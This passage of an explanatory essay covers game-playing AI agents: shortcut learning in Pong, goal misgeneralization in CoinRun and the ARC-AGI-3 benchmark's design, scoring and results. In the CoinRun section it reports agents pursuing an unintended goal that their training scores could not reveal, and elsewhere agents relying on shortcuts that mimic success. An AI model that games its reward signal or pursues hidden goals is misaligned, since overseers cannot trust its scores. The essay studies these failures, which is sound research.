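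Lack of skill doesn't explain a drop in performance on an easier version of a game, as it might on a harder one. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts, patterns that happen to predict success in the original game but have little to do with how it works.

Suppose the computer's paddle in Pong always moves level with the ball. An agent could then learn to follow the opposing paddle and ignore the ball. It would score as well as an agent that tracked the ball, but it would do worse if the opponent stopped moving, even though that would make the game easier. MuZero's training does not prevent this shortcut, because its model has to predict rewards and values, and the paddle's height predicts them as well as the ball's height does while the paddle and ball move together.

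The agents could not practise the new versions, and an agent that fails at first may still relearn quickly. People also bring a lifetime of other experience to a changed game. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the agents had learned than of how well their algorithms learn. It still lowers the value of the scores in the MuZero paper, since all of them come from agents playing the version of the game they had trained on.

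*HackAtari* suggests neurosymbolic agents as a remedy. These learn separate, explicit skills that designers can adjust or recombine when the game changes. Another is to vary the game during training. MuZero's results on Procgen levels support this, since they improved steadily as the number of training levels grew.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the wall earn the same reward on every one of these levels, so no amount of training on them could favour one goal over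 the other.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents often missed it and ran on to the end of the level. They were still good at jumping and avoiding enemies, but they used these skills to pursue a goal that nobody had intended or could have detected from their training scores.

Even the test score can mislead. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which collected it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it when it missed. Its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Researchers therefore need to know how often an agent would pick up the coin by accident. The 2021 study estimated this with an invisible coin. Its agents missed the real coin less often than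 the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some influence on where they went.

A little variety in training can remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. But designers have to know which two goals to separate. In CoinRun, the two goals are obvious once someone has seen the agent fail. In a simulation as rich as the one Ineffable Intelligence hopes to build, far more goals could fit the same rewards, and nobody could list them all in advance.

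### What games measure well

Researchers could find all these weaknesses because games are easy to alter and score. They moved a coin or simplified a level, ran the agent many times, and counted how often it succeeded. Testing an agent that writes essays or gives medical advice this way would be much harder, because people would have to judge every answer and might disagree.

Performance in competitive games is also not limited to the human level. An exam can usually test only what the examiner knows how to mark, but a Go program can keep improving against better opponents long after it has passed the best human player. This is why self-play could show that AlphaZero was finding strategies people had missed.

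People have blind spots in Go too. Professionals studied the game for centuries without finding ideas that a program discovered in days, so a gap in a player's ability isn't enough to show that the player lacks general intelligence. But an expert who lost to the same trick twice would study it before the third game, while KataGo's weights don't change between games, so it can lose in the same way indefinitely. A better test of general ability would measure how quickly a player works out something new.

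### The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. In the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that leading models had probably trained on many similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly identified in its reasoning which colours the puzzles' numbers stood for, although the instructions never mentioned colours.

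The new test consists of 135 short video games, of which 110 are private. Each appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, model how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. MuZero, by comparison, received a reward signal that defined its goal.

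The designers tried to remove the advantages of prior knowledge and luck:

- The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, fall and collide.
- The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.
- Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although some introductory levels are easier than this.
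- Two games count as too similar if one program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs would need.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels but never solves the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. An agent that solves all five but takes twice as many actions scores only 25%. A low score can therefore conceal a lot of solved levels.

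### How well people do

The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people completed each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about ten members of the public tried each game once, without training, and that the designers dropped any game that fewer than two of them completed. All ten people who tried one of the 25 public games completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Over the whole public set, which is easier than the private set, the published figures add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%.

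The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. An AI system that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical person would. The selection of games also favours people, because the foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and rejected any that too few could solve, but didn't select games for being easy for AI.

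### How well AI systems do

At the launch in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs from two slightly later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which also scored below 1%. In a painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action turned a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. In another game it found the right kind of move, then aimed at the wrong target and began to follow a progress bar that did not exist. GPT-5.5 misidentified an unfamiliar game as Breakout, which was in its training data, and chose its moves according to the wrong rules.

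Six months later, scores were much higher. According to ARC Prize's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and the best models of September and November solved nearly everything. The table gives their results in two set-ups. The figures for the standard set-up come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up | Best reported score |
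|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long. OpenAI had argued for this approach in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official set-up of the time, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

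In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The weights were the same throughout, so the standard scores mostly reflect how hard it is to keep track of a game through one's own notes. Memory made a similar difference to AdA, which could not adapt to new rules when its designers gave it a simpler memory.

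GPT-6 Astra was also efficient. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Brute-force methods still do, but the best models tend to play at about human efficiency or better once they have figured out how a game works.

GPT-6 Astra kept working notes in a compact notation of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. In a separate trial, where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared predictions with what actually happened. These programs amount to an explicit world model, built and corrected within a single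 game, whereas MuZero needed billions of frames to adjust its weights.

### What a perfect score leaves open

This is close to the ability that simulated training is supposed to produce, but the systems that have it are language models trained extensively on human data. Agents closer to MuZero's approach have done less well. At a preview contest in 2025, the winning entry from Tufa Labs used a small network and reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the image on the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. By June 2026 ARC Prize was awarding the same team a prize for a small language model that plays by writing and running Python. The team later won the year's main ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

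ARC-AGI-3 also only partly solves the problem of skill gained through experience. It counts every move in a new game but no earlier practice, while Chollet's definition would include both. Because the test games are hidden, developers can't train on them, but they can train on thousands of similar games. The foundation acknowledges that such preparation could raise a score without improving any other ability. The score also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

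*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the ARC-AGI tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. An early experiment with ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the risk. Researchers at Duke University built supporting software for Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at a few of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The latest results are harder to dismiss this way because the models achieved them across dozens of private games with general-purpose software.

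The ARC Prize Foundation does not regard a perfect score on its games as proof of general intelligence. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite goal, whereas many real problems have uncertain outcomes and no agreed endpoint. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a player to invent new ideas.
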